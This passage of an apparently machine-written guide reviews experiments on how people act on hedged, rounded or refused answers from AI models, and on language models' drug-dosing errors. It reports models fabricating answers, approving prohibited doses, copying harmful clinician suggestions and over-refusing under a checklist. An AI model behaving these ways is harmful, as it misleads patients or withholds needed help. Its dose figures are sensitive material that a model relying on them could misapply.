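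| Information added to the temperature | Extra cost, more accurate forecasts | Extra cost, less accurate forecasts | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Chance as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Chance as a frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Both ways of stating the chance led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone. The recommendation did not, although a student who always followed it would have had no extra cost. The students knew that the system took the costs and the uncertainty into account, but they couldn't see the chance of freezing or the threshold. During the less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the system recommended salt every night. Since the average chance was only 36%, most of those nights stayed above freezing, and the good advice could have looked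 like a series of false alarms to students who didn't know the reason for it.

But students who saw percentages often didn't realize that an unlikely freeze could still be worth preventing. Those who reported using a cut-off said they salted at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best threshold. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw probabilities described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. When the more accurate forecasts put the chance of freezing between 17% and 23%, which was high enough to justify salting, students with percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

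An assistant could write, "I'd salt the roads. There's only a 20% chance of ice, but the penalty for icy roads is six times the cost of the salt." This gives the user an action, the chance behind it and the reason a low chance is enough. For a lunch order, it could write, "I'd order 45 meals. I expect about 40 guests, but running out would be worse than having leftovers."

The figures in the table come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who started with the less accurate ones, the wording made no significant difference, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved. Better wording may therefore help little if an assistant's first few answers were wrong.

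### What a round number suggests

"Roast for 50 minutes" and "roast for 47.3 minutes" each name one value, but "47.3" suggests that somebody measured or calculated the time. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* explains why listeners take "one hundred" as approximate and "ninety-seven" as precise. Speakers prefer numbers that are short or that stand out on a scale, so they often use a round number for anything near it. They have no similar reason to say "ninety-seven" when they mean roughly a hundred.

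*The Rationality of Round Interpretation* develops this into a probability argument. Suppose a friend says that 50 people came to a party, and the true number was equally likely to be anything from 45 to 54. If the friend was rounding to the nearest ten, they would have said "50" in all ten cases. If they were giving an exact count, they would have said it in only one. A listener who first thought rounding and exact counting were equally likely should now think rounding is ten times as likely, a probability of 91%. If the friend had said "47", the listener could rule out rounding to the nearest ten.

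People can also mistake precision for knowledge. Teigen and Juanchich cite work by Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues in which speakers who used precise numbers seemed more confident than those who used round ones. If listeners apply the confidence heuristic, they may give "47.3 minutes" more weight than "50 minutes" when both are guesses. Computer programs easily produce such figures. A recipe's 400°F converts to 204.4°C, but the assistant should write 200°C, because the cook chose a round number and most likely never tested 204.4 against 200.

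Rounding is safe as long as the rounded value is still a good choice. For the lunch with an open invitation, the best order was 47 meals, with an expected loss of 11.2. Ordering 45 raises the loss only to about 11.5, so the assistant can recommend 45 and avoid implying more precision than it has. Ordering 40 would raise the loss to 16, which is too large an increase to accept for a rounder number. If two rounded values are otherwise about equally good, it makes sense to choose the one that makes the worse kind of error less likely.

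Adding "about" to a round number usually changes little, since readers already treat it as approximate. It makes more difference before "47", which readers would otherwise take as exact. In a recommendation, "about" can also leave the user with another choice, so it is clearer to write "Order 45. A few more or fewer won't matter." If a round number has to be exact, as with a tax threshold of £50,000, the assistant should say "exactly".

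### The pull of a named number

Two of the studies by Gaertig and Simmons measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. For football scores, the average was 0.30 with a best guess alone and 0.32 with a range, a difference that could be due to chance. For Covid-19 deaths, the averages were 0.48 and 0.52. A host who planned to order 35 meals and is then advised to order 45 would order 38 at a weight of 0.3 and 40 at a weight of 0.5.

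These averages may combine very different reactions. A weight of 0.3 could mean that everybody moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopt it completely and the others ignore it. An adviser therefore shouldn't exaggerate to make up for users' caution. To move the host from 35 to 45 at a weight of 0.3, the adviser would have to recommend 68 meals, and a host who trusted the adviser completely would order all 68.

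Moving towards advice can be sensible, since the adviser may know more, but it can also be anchoring, which can happen even when the number carries no information, as in O'Hagan's experiment. The advice studies can't separate the two. Participants also gave their own estimates first, so they had a figure to stick to. Someone who asks an assistant for an oven temperature often has no figure in mind, so the assistant's number may influence them more than these weights suggest, though the studies don't test this.

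If so, an assistant should be careful with every number in its answer, including those it doesn't recommend. "Some recipes go up to 220°C, but I'd use 200°C" makes the cook think of 220 for no benefit. A bare "160 to 220°C" doesn't avoid anchoring either, since it gives two numbers, both poor choices for these vegetables.

The assistant can also ask what the user knows before naming a figure. A host who has run the same lunch for five years may know better than the assistant how many people turn up. If the assistant says "40" first, the host may adjust a good estimate towards a worse one. Asking "How many came last year?" lets the host answer before the assistant's number can influence them. The IDEA protocol guards against anchoring in a similar way.

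### Rewriting a bad answer

The following answer to the question about carrots and parsnips contains several of these faults:

> I'm not completely sure, but people usually roast root vegetables somewhere between 160 and 220°C, with 204.4°C being common. The right temperature depends on many factors, including your oven, the size of the pieces and how crisp you like them.

It could become:

> Roast them at 200°C, or 180°C in a fan oven. Ten degrees either way is fine. Check them after 25 minutes. If the edges are dark and the middles are still hard, turn the oven down by 20 degrees and keep roasting.

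The new answer drops "I'm not completely sure", and the experiments support this fairly well. That phrase lowered ratings of advisers in the 2018 studies, and van der Bles and colleagues found that general statements of uncertainty lowered trust in numbers. The phrase also gave the cook nothing to act on. The assistant is still unsure how long the vegetables will take, but "check them after 25 minutes" conveys this and tells the cook what to do.

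The same sources give some support for putting a value next to the range. However, the ranges in the experiments showed where the truth might lie, while "ten degrees either way" is a range of acceptable settings. Cooks would probably welcome this at least as much, but this is a judgement. The width of the range also matters. The original 60-degree span was so wide that the cook learned very little from it, which is the drawback of safe ranges that Yaniv and Foster described.

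Starting with the value is also a judgement, because Gaertig and Simmons didn't directly compare putting the range first with putting it second. The range came before the best guess in their sports studies and after it in the survey study, and in both cases people followed the advice more when it included a range. The reasons to start with 200°C are that some cooks will read no further and that the first number may act as an anchor.

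The condition about the fan oven comes second because it is the most likely reason for 200°C to be wrong. None of these experiments tested conditional values, so the reason for including it is the earlier oven calculation. The rewrite leaves out the size of the pieces and how crisp the cook likes the vegetables. Both affect the cooking time, but the cook can adjust for them at the 25-minute check.

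The instruction to check has no direct experimental support here either. It relies on the cook being able to act before the vegetables burn, so it has to include a visible sign to look for and what to do about it, unlike "adjust as needed."

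## How people act on hedged and committed answers from language models

The rewritten answer about roasting vegetables left out "I'm not completely sure" because people think less of advisers who say it. But if an assistant is often wrong, its users may be better off with a lower opinion of it. Several experiments with language models have tested whether hedges protect people from bad answers, and the results depend largely on which answers are hedged.

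### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Reliance means acting on advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question language models' answers in real conversations, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A cook can distrust an assistant and still set the oven to the 200°C it recommends because there is nobody else to ask. Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one.

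Experiments often measure reliance by how many of a model's answers people agree with, but a fall in agreement can be good or bad. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. After a change of wording, the user rejects ten more answers, so agreement falls from 90% to 80%. If those ten are all wrong, the user now accepts 8 wrong answers instead of 18. If they are all right, the user loses ten right answers and still accepts 18 wrong ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to count right and wrong answers separately.

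### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few of them could have answered from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. The first of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

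| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but these differences could be due to chance. No group with AI did better than the people without it, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw answers without hedges were correct only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

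The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to how likely the AI was to be wrong. They could still help because users could check better sources. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges may also have made people warier of every answer. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group was correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that never saw a hedge.

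It would be a mistake to conclude that random hedges help in general. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the losses and gains balance when

3.0 × p = 8.4 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 74%. The impersonal hedges cost more on right answers (11.7 points) and gained 15.2 points on wrong ones, so they break even at 57%. An assistant that is right nine times in ten is well above both thresholds, and hedging its answers at random would make its users less accurate if they reacted in the same way. These estimates are rough, and people might react differently to an assistant they knew to be better.

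First-person hedges also reduced people's wish to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not. Gaertig and Simmons had similarly found that people rate advisers lower for saying they are unsure but accept uncertainty about the event itself. With the Copilot answers, however, first-person hedges were also the ones that clearly improved users' answers.

### What users can tell from an answer

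To hedge well, an assistant needs some idea of when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with how confident 301 participants were in those answers. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

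One way to score such estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing gives 50%. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) scored between 75% and 78%, but the people reading their answers scored only 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about their errors that their normal wording left out. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

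Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and at three lengths. They used every level for every question, whatever the model's real confidence. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer, but the longer explanations didn't make them any better at spotting errors. An assistant that adds a paragraph about caramelisation to "200°C" may therefore make a cook surer of the temperature without giving any evidence for it.

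The exact phrase can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's", and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". They relied on only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", fewer than with "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to be sure. These differences are far larger than the six-point drop in the medical experiment, where participants also had a full answer with links to judge by. More confidence doesn't always increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which trust increased at medium levels of uncertainty.

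Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the cases in their data where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used an assistant that consistently hedged this way.

Even so, people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know which answer to choose instead. They had only their own knowledge and the model's response, whereas the people answering medical questions could search the web.

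The same problem arises with quantities. A cook who reads "I'm not sure it's 200°C" knows that the temperature may be wrong, but not whether to turn the dial up or down.

### Why hedging every answer doesn't help

Suppose again that an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. This time it hedges 25 of the 100, and it can identify the wrong answers fairly accurately.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
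|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Not hedged | 70 | 5 | 93% |

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 25, including 15 of the wrong ones. A user who checks the hedged answers will find 15 of the 20 errors. If the assistant had hedged 25 answers at random, the same amount of checking would find only about 5. If it hedges all 100, the hedges don't help the user choose which answers to check, so the user has to check everything, check nothing, or guess.

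Bayes' rule gives the general result. The odds that a hedged answer is wrong are the odds for any answer multiplied by

P(hedge if wrong) / P(hedge if right).

In the table this ratio is (15/20)/(10/80) = 6, so a hedge raises the odds of an error from 20:80 to 120:80, a probability of 60%. An assistant that hedges every answer or hedges at random has a ratio of 1, so its hedges give the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

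Users may react to a hedge on every answer by following fewer answers. If 80 of 100 answers are right and users go from accepting 90% of both right and wrong answers to accepting 70%, they avoid 4 wrong answers and lose 16 right ones. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. A general warning can correct someone who believes that the assistant never makes mistakes, but the assistant doesn't need to repeat it in every answer. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), overcautious probabilities from an image classifier improved novices' own calibration, but those probabilities varied from one image to the next, unlike a hedge that is the same on every answer.

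Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI model tries to pick it from a set of similar pieces. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. Those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones.

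Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge only when the choice was wrong. These participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The descriptions account for some of this improvement, but the hedges helped most. An assistant couldn't place its hedges this accurately, because it doesn't know which of its choices are wrong, as the researchers did.

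Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which barely beat chance at identifying errors, scoring about 55% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. People deferred to these hedges too, but didn't make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges placed this badly can do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should, but hardly changed when the set contained confusable pieces, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Participants only judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved while solving a puzzle with the AI.

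Hedges can also mislead people more than randomly placed hedges would. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites earlier research that found English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Such a model has a ratio below 1, and people who trust its wording will check the more accurate answers and follow the less accurate ones.

### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

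An answer usually contains several claims, and an assistant may be more certain of some than of others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show uncertainty in finer detail. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw the answer with its words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned to each.

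| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for the whole answer or for each argument made people less confident in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. None of the displays significantly affected how accurate people were.

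The diagram of arguments also discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked on a source link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a check in itself. It was not a reliable one, because the researchers deliberately used the kind of scores that current systems produce, which are often too confident. Some participants noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers.

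The displays may also have made little difference because participants were already cautious. Many who saw no uncertainty information said they had checked the answers because they knew AI makes mistakes. All participants were supposed to have a degree and some experience with language models, so they may have been more careful than most users.

Shading words by their probability is particularly unsuitable for a recommended quantity. A model may give "200" a low probability because it could equally well have written "about 200" or "a hot oven", which isn't evidence that the temperature is wrong. It may also give "200" a high probability because most recipes contain that number, even if this user has a fan oven and needs a lower temperature. A cook needs to know how far the temperature could be from the best one, which the shading doesn't show.

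### When no answer comes

An assistant that isn't sure can also decline to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, which scored nearly two points below answers on average. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

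People who saw only two refusals were more satisfied when the AI added that it had found too little information or conflicting information (1.91 versus 1.23). For people who saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could be due to chance.

Participants didn't find the AI's remaining answers more credible when it refused to answer some questions. They were right not to, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions regardless of how likely the AI was to be wrong, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. An assistant that declines when it doesn't know should be right more often when it does answer, and people might learn to value its refusals, but this experiment didn't test that.

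Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction, so their results don't show what people do after a refusal. Someone who needs an oven temperature may search for a recipe, ask again or guess, as McDowell and Kause's participants did when they read that evidence was lacking. But an invented answer is no safer. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI character made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

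An assistant can often admit that it doesn't know one quantity, rather than invent a value, and still recommend a value for another. For example, it can recommend ordering 45 meals while saying that it doesn't know how long the particular caterer needs to prepare them.

### Advice that is a number

Few experiments have tested how people act on a quantity from a language model, and neither of the two described below compares hedged with unhedged advice. Most studies, including *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), use questions with one correct answer. That paper's experiment showed some people a model's answer alone and others the answer with its stated confidence, but it used only yes-or-no questions. Such studies test what people believe more than how they act, because someone who rejects "yes" is left with "no", whereas someone who rejects 200°C still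 has to choose another temperature.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate, some of them after chatting with a language model or another person. They judged the model to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the final donations of people advised by the model did not differ from those of people who had human advice or no advice.

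This may be because the advice was close to what people would have done anyway. When advisers suggested an amount, the model's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the humans' averaged £35.9. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, and the model tended to accommodate the user's point of view. A donation is also a matter of preference, so ignoring the advice can't be called under-reliance.

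In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played a game in which they made forecasts for a city, received numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. In rounds with two recommendations, one labelled as coming from an organisation's AI system and the other from a personal AI, participants gave weight to both and kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecasts. The researchers controlled the numbers, so the result shows how people treat advice labelled as AI without the explanation or hedging a real assistant would add.

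People who move only part of the way towards good advice are under-relying on it, but this may do less harm than it seems. For the lunch with an open invitation, the best order was 47 meals. A host who planned to order 40 and moved four-tenths of the way towards 47 would order 43. The expected loss would fall from 16.0 to 12.6, compared with 11.2 for an order of 47, so the host would get about 70% of the benefit of following the advice completely. Someone who rejects a correct "yes" gets none of the benefit, so yes-or-no experiments may exaggerate the harm of under-reliance for quantities where a near miss is almost as good as the best value. They are a better guide where a small error sharply increases the loss, as with a setting that either works or crashes the program.

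Records of real conversations can't easily fill this gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that these records show what users say next but not most of their later decisions. A cook who reads "200°C" and leaves the chat may have followed the advice, chosen 180°C or not made the dish at all.

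## Recommending doses and other values that can cause harm

A wrong dose of a drug can damage someone's liver. Doctors and nurses rarely know exactly how a patient will respond to a drug, but they still have to name a dose. Medicine has rules for choosing one despite this uncertainty, and an AI assistant can use many of them for any value that could hurt someone.

### Aiming between too little and too much

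A drug's therapeutic window is the range of concentrations in the body that are high enough to work but low enough to be safe. The antibiotic cefepime, for example, has to stay above the concentration that stops bacteria from growing, but too much can harm the nervous system.

A doctor chooses the dose of a drug, but the same dose produces different blood concentrations in different people. Suppose a drug works above 10 mg per litre of blood and becomes toxic above 20. Concentrations follow a lognormal distribution across patients, like the migration times earlier, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3.

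| Median concentration the dose produces | Patients with too little | Patients with too much |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 mg per litre | 12% | 12% |
| 10.6 mg per litre | 42% | 2% |

If a toxic concentration is nine times as bad as an ineffective one, the lower dose has the smallest expected loss, even though it is ineffective for two patients in five. Unequal losses can lower a recommendation, as here, or raise it, as with the lunch order. The doctor can then watch the symptoms or measure the concentration, and raise the dose for patients who need more. But starting low is a bad plan when delay is dangerous, so a patient with a severe infection may need a large first dose.

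If the same drug became toxic only above 40 mg per litre, a dose aimed at 20 mg per litre would leave about 1% of patients on either side of the window. One printed dose could then suit nearly every adult, whereas with a narrow window somebody has to fit the dose to each patient.

Adjusting a dose takes time because a drug builds up over repeated doses. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. After one half-life of regular dosing, the concentration reaches 50% of its final level, and after four it reaches 94%, so a doctor who raises the dose before then is responding to a level that is still rising.

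Children's doses often depend on weight. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical calculation. A 10 kg child needs 10 mg per kg of the painkiller dipyrone, from a bottle containing 1.25 g per 5 ml. The dose is 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the child needs 0.4 ml. A misplaced decimal point would make it 4 ml.

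Kidney function matters for drugs that leave the body in urine. If healthy kidneys do a share f of the work of removing a drug, and a patient's kidneys work at a fraction k of normal, a common rule multiplies the usual daily dose by

1 − f × (1 − k).

If a drug has f = 0.8 and the patient's kidneys work at a quarter of normal, the patient needs 40% of the usual daily dose. The rule assumes that kidney function is stable. When kidneys have just failed, the usual blood test lags behind the damage, so the rule gives too high a dose.

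### Why a label gives a dose, an interval and a ceiling

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) used the official American labels of common painkillers to build a test for language models. For adults, the Extra Strength Tylenol label gives a dose of 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain) every 6 hours, with a maximum of 3,000 mg in 24 hours.

Someone who followed only the dose and the interval could take four doses a day, or 4,000 mg, which is a third above the ceiling. With only the ceiling to follow, they could take all 3,000 mg at once. The model GPT-4o-mini made a mistake of this kind when it approved 2,000 mg twice a day. It compared the total with a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg and overlooked the limit on a single dose. The ceiling also has to cover every product with the same ingredient, so someone who has taken a cold remedy containing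 acetaminophen can take less Tylenol that day.

The label for Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, also tells adults how to choose between two doses. It says to take one 200 mg tablet, or two if one doesn't work. "One to two tablets" would allow the same doses but wouldn't tell adults which to try first.

### When a nurse may choose from a range

Hospital doctors write range orders, such as "1 to 2 tablets every 4 hours as needed", including for opioids. Patients differ in how much pain relief they need, and a range order lets a nurse adjust the dose without leaving the patient in pain while someone finds the doctor.

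In *The Use of As-Needed Range Orders in the Management of Acute Pain* (2004), two American professional societies say the largest dose in a range should be at least twice the smallest, but generally no more than four times. A range of 2 to 8 mg is therefore acceptable, but 2 to 10 mg is generally too wide. A patient who is new to opioids should get the lowest dose first. *Pain Control: IV Opioid Range Orders for Acute Pain Management* adds that hospitals need clear protocols for carrying out these orders, which should take account of the patient's age and other illnesses. It also advises against ranges of frequency. An order for "1 to 2 tablets every 4 to 6 hours", for example, permits 4 to 12 tablets a day.

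One way to misread a range order is to match the dose to a pain score, with one tablet for a score of 4 out of 10 and two for a score of 8. The American Society for Pain Management Nursing opposes setting opioid doses by pain score alone. It noted in *Pain Management Nursing* (2016) that no research shows that a specific dose relieves pain of a specific intensity in all patients. The practice can be dangerous. Vila and colleagues reported in 2005 that opioid oversedation at one hospital rose from 11 to 24.5 episodes per 100,000 inpatient days after staff began treating pain by numerical ratings.

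Other staff mistakenly believe that range orders are forbidden. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has no standard prohibiting them, according to an article summarised in ECRI's *Journal of PeriAnesthesia Nursing Looks at Strategies for Pain Management* (2018). ASPMN's *Position Statements & Guidelines* lists a statement on range orders that the society revised in November 2023.

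A range order works because a trained person examines the patient, picks one dose and then checks its effect. A patient at home who reads "200 to 400 mg" in an assistant's answer has nobody to do this, so the assistant should say which dose to start with and when to change it, as the Advil label does.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Doctors sometimes have to treat patients before good evidence exists. GRADE allows for this by rating evidence and recommendations separately. For guidelines, its handbook defines certainty as how sure one can be that the estimates are adequate to support a recommendation. A panel may therefore have enough evidence to choose a treatment without knowing exactly how large its benefit is.

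According to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*, a strong recommendation should suit all or almost all patients, so a doctor needn't review the evidence carefully with each one. With a weak, or conditional, recommendation, a patient with unusual priorities might reasonably choose differently.

*Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* lists the exceptions to GRADE's usual rule against strong recommendations on weak evidence. The first is when a treatment may help in a life-threatening situation. Its example is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, and is bleeding inside the skull. A panel can strongly recommend vitamin K or plasma to restore clotting, because waiting for better evidence could be fatal.

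The other exceptions mostly favour caution. A panel can recommend strongly against a treatment with an uncertain benefit and well-established harm, or one with a modest benefit and a possible catastrophic harm. If two treatments seem equally effective, it can strongly recommend the one that appears safer. An assistant that softened its wording whenever the evidence was weak would sound hesitant in an emergency and when warning someone off a dangerous drug.

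### Where language models go wrong

Arithmetic is now one of the easier parts of recommending a dose. In 2024, Levin and colleagues gave nine paediatric calculations to 101 nurses and three language models. The nurses averaged 93%, GPT-4o and a Claude model got everything right, and the small Llama 3 8B scored 67%, with wrong answers that were all too low. But perfect arithmetic doesn't make a model good at judging prescriptions. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested four systems, including GPT-5, on finding errors in 60 paediatric prescriptions, and their accuracy ranged from 53% to 93%.

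Ordinary software can do the calculation instead. Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, connected a chatbot to tested medical calculators. On questions written as full sentences, calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero, though the chatbot still answered only 86.4% of the questions correctly. Such tools also help people. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports that in simulated resuscitations of children, a dosing app cut the share of doses that were more than 10% wrong from 36.2% to 15.5%.

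Kousar and colleagues tested whether models could apply a drug label to a real situation. They collected 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about taking acetaminophen or ibuprofen. The correct answer was "yes" for 74, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for the 42 that lacked a necessary fact or needed a clinician's judgement. Eight models got between 44.8% and 62.2% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses.

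The researchers then added a checklist to the prompt, or the facts from the label, or both. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Added to the prompt | All answers correct | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| Checklist | 30.9% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Label facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

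With the checklist, the model approved no prohibited dose, but it correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer. It would have received a perfect score on an evaluation that counted only dangerous approvals. The label facts raised accuracy in all eight models but made six of them worse at recognising ambiguous cases, perhaps because a model given the rule applies it more readily.

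The test also didn't allow conditional values. If someone asks whether they can take two more Extra Strength caplets without saying when they took the last ones, answering "ambiguous" is correct but unhelpful. The user probably knows when they took the last caplets and how many they've had, so an assistant could reply, "Yes, if it's been at least 6 hours and you've had no more than 4 in the past 24 hours."

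A missing fact is more dangerous with insulin. Rapid-acting insulin keeps working for several hours, so a second injection can add to the first and push glucose dangerously low. For *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from imaginary caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes and high blood glucose. The share of answers that recommended insulin immediately without an adequate warning about earlier doses ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer interface. Such answers became very rare when the question mentioned a recent injection or meal. The models evidently could take earlier insulin into account, but often didn't bring it up themselves.

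For *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature, and the rate ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. When the same person repeated a question, ChatGPT's highest daily dose was on average 469% above its lowest. All of Claude's answers acknowledged uncertainty and none of ChatGPT's did, but neither chatbot reliably gave the right dose. In one answer, Claude worked through a series of equations and then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a toddler who needed 800 to 1,200 mg.

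Those were free versions from the summer of 2025, and the cases would be hard for specialists. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) tested still older systems on 100 elderly patients. Three of the four chatbots gave worse answers for patients with poorer kidney function, for whom the adjustment matters most.

Some disagreements between models and doctors may reflect different attitudes to risk. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, compared starting doses of insulin for 60 women with diabetes in pregnancy. The clinicians' doses averaged 13.3 units a day less than ChatGPT's. The comparison doesn't show which doses were better, but the clinicians could see the women again and raise their doses.

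### When the question already contains a number

Someone who asks "Is 1,500 mg all right?" gives the assistant an anchor. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied a similar influence using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, first without clinician input and then after a simulated clinician shared a diagnosis and plan.

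Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the expert's list contained that diagnosis. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. Models also repeated harmful suggestions. Of the suggestions that doctors had rated as potentially causing severe harm, GPT-4o repeated 90% at least once in 20 runs, although it was prompted to do its own analysis.

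When the clinician's message began with "I am not confident in my reasoning", the number of harmful suggestions that models consistently repeated fell sharply, and the models still benefited from expert input. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs also cut the severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%.

The study covered diagnoses and next steps, so its figures don't apply to doses, but it supports looking up a dose before considering the user's number. Running the model repeatedly could also reveal the wild variation that Hambrick and colleagues found, but not an error the model makes every time. In Kousar and colleagues' test, models gave their most common answer in 80% to 94% of runs but were right far less often.

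### The harm of leaving something out

An assistant that avoids medical recommendations altogether because of these errors could also cause harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both the harm from doing the wrong thing and the harm from failing to do the right one. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Specialists and other doctors then rated 4,249 possible actions for both kinds of harm.

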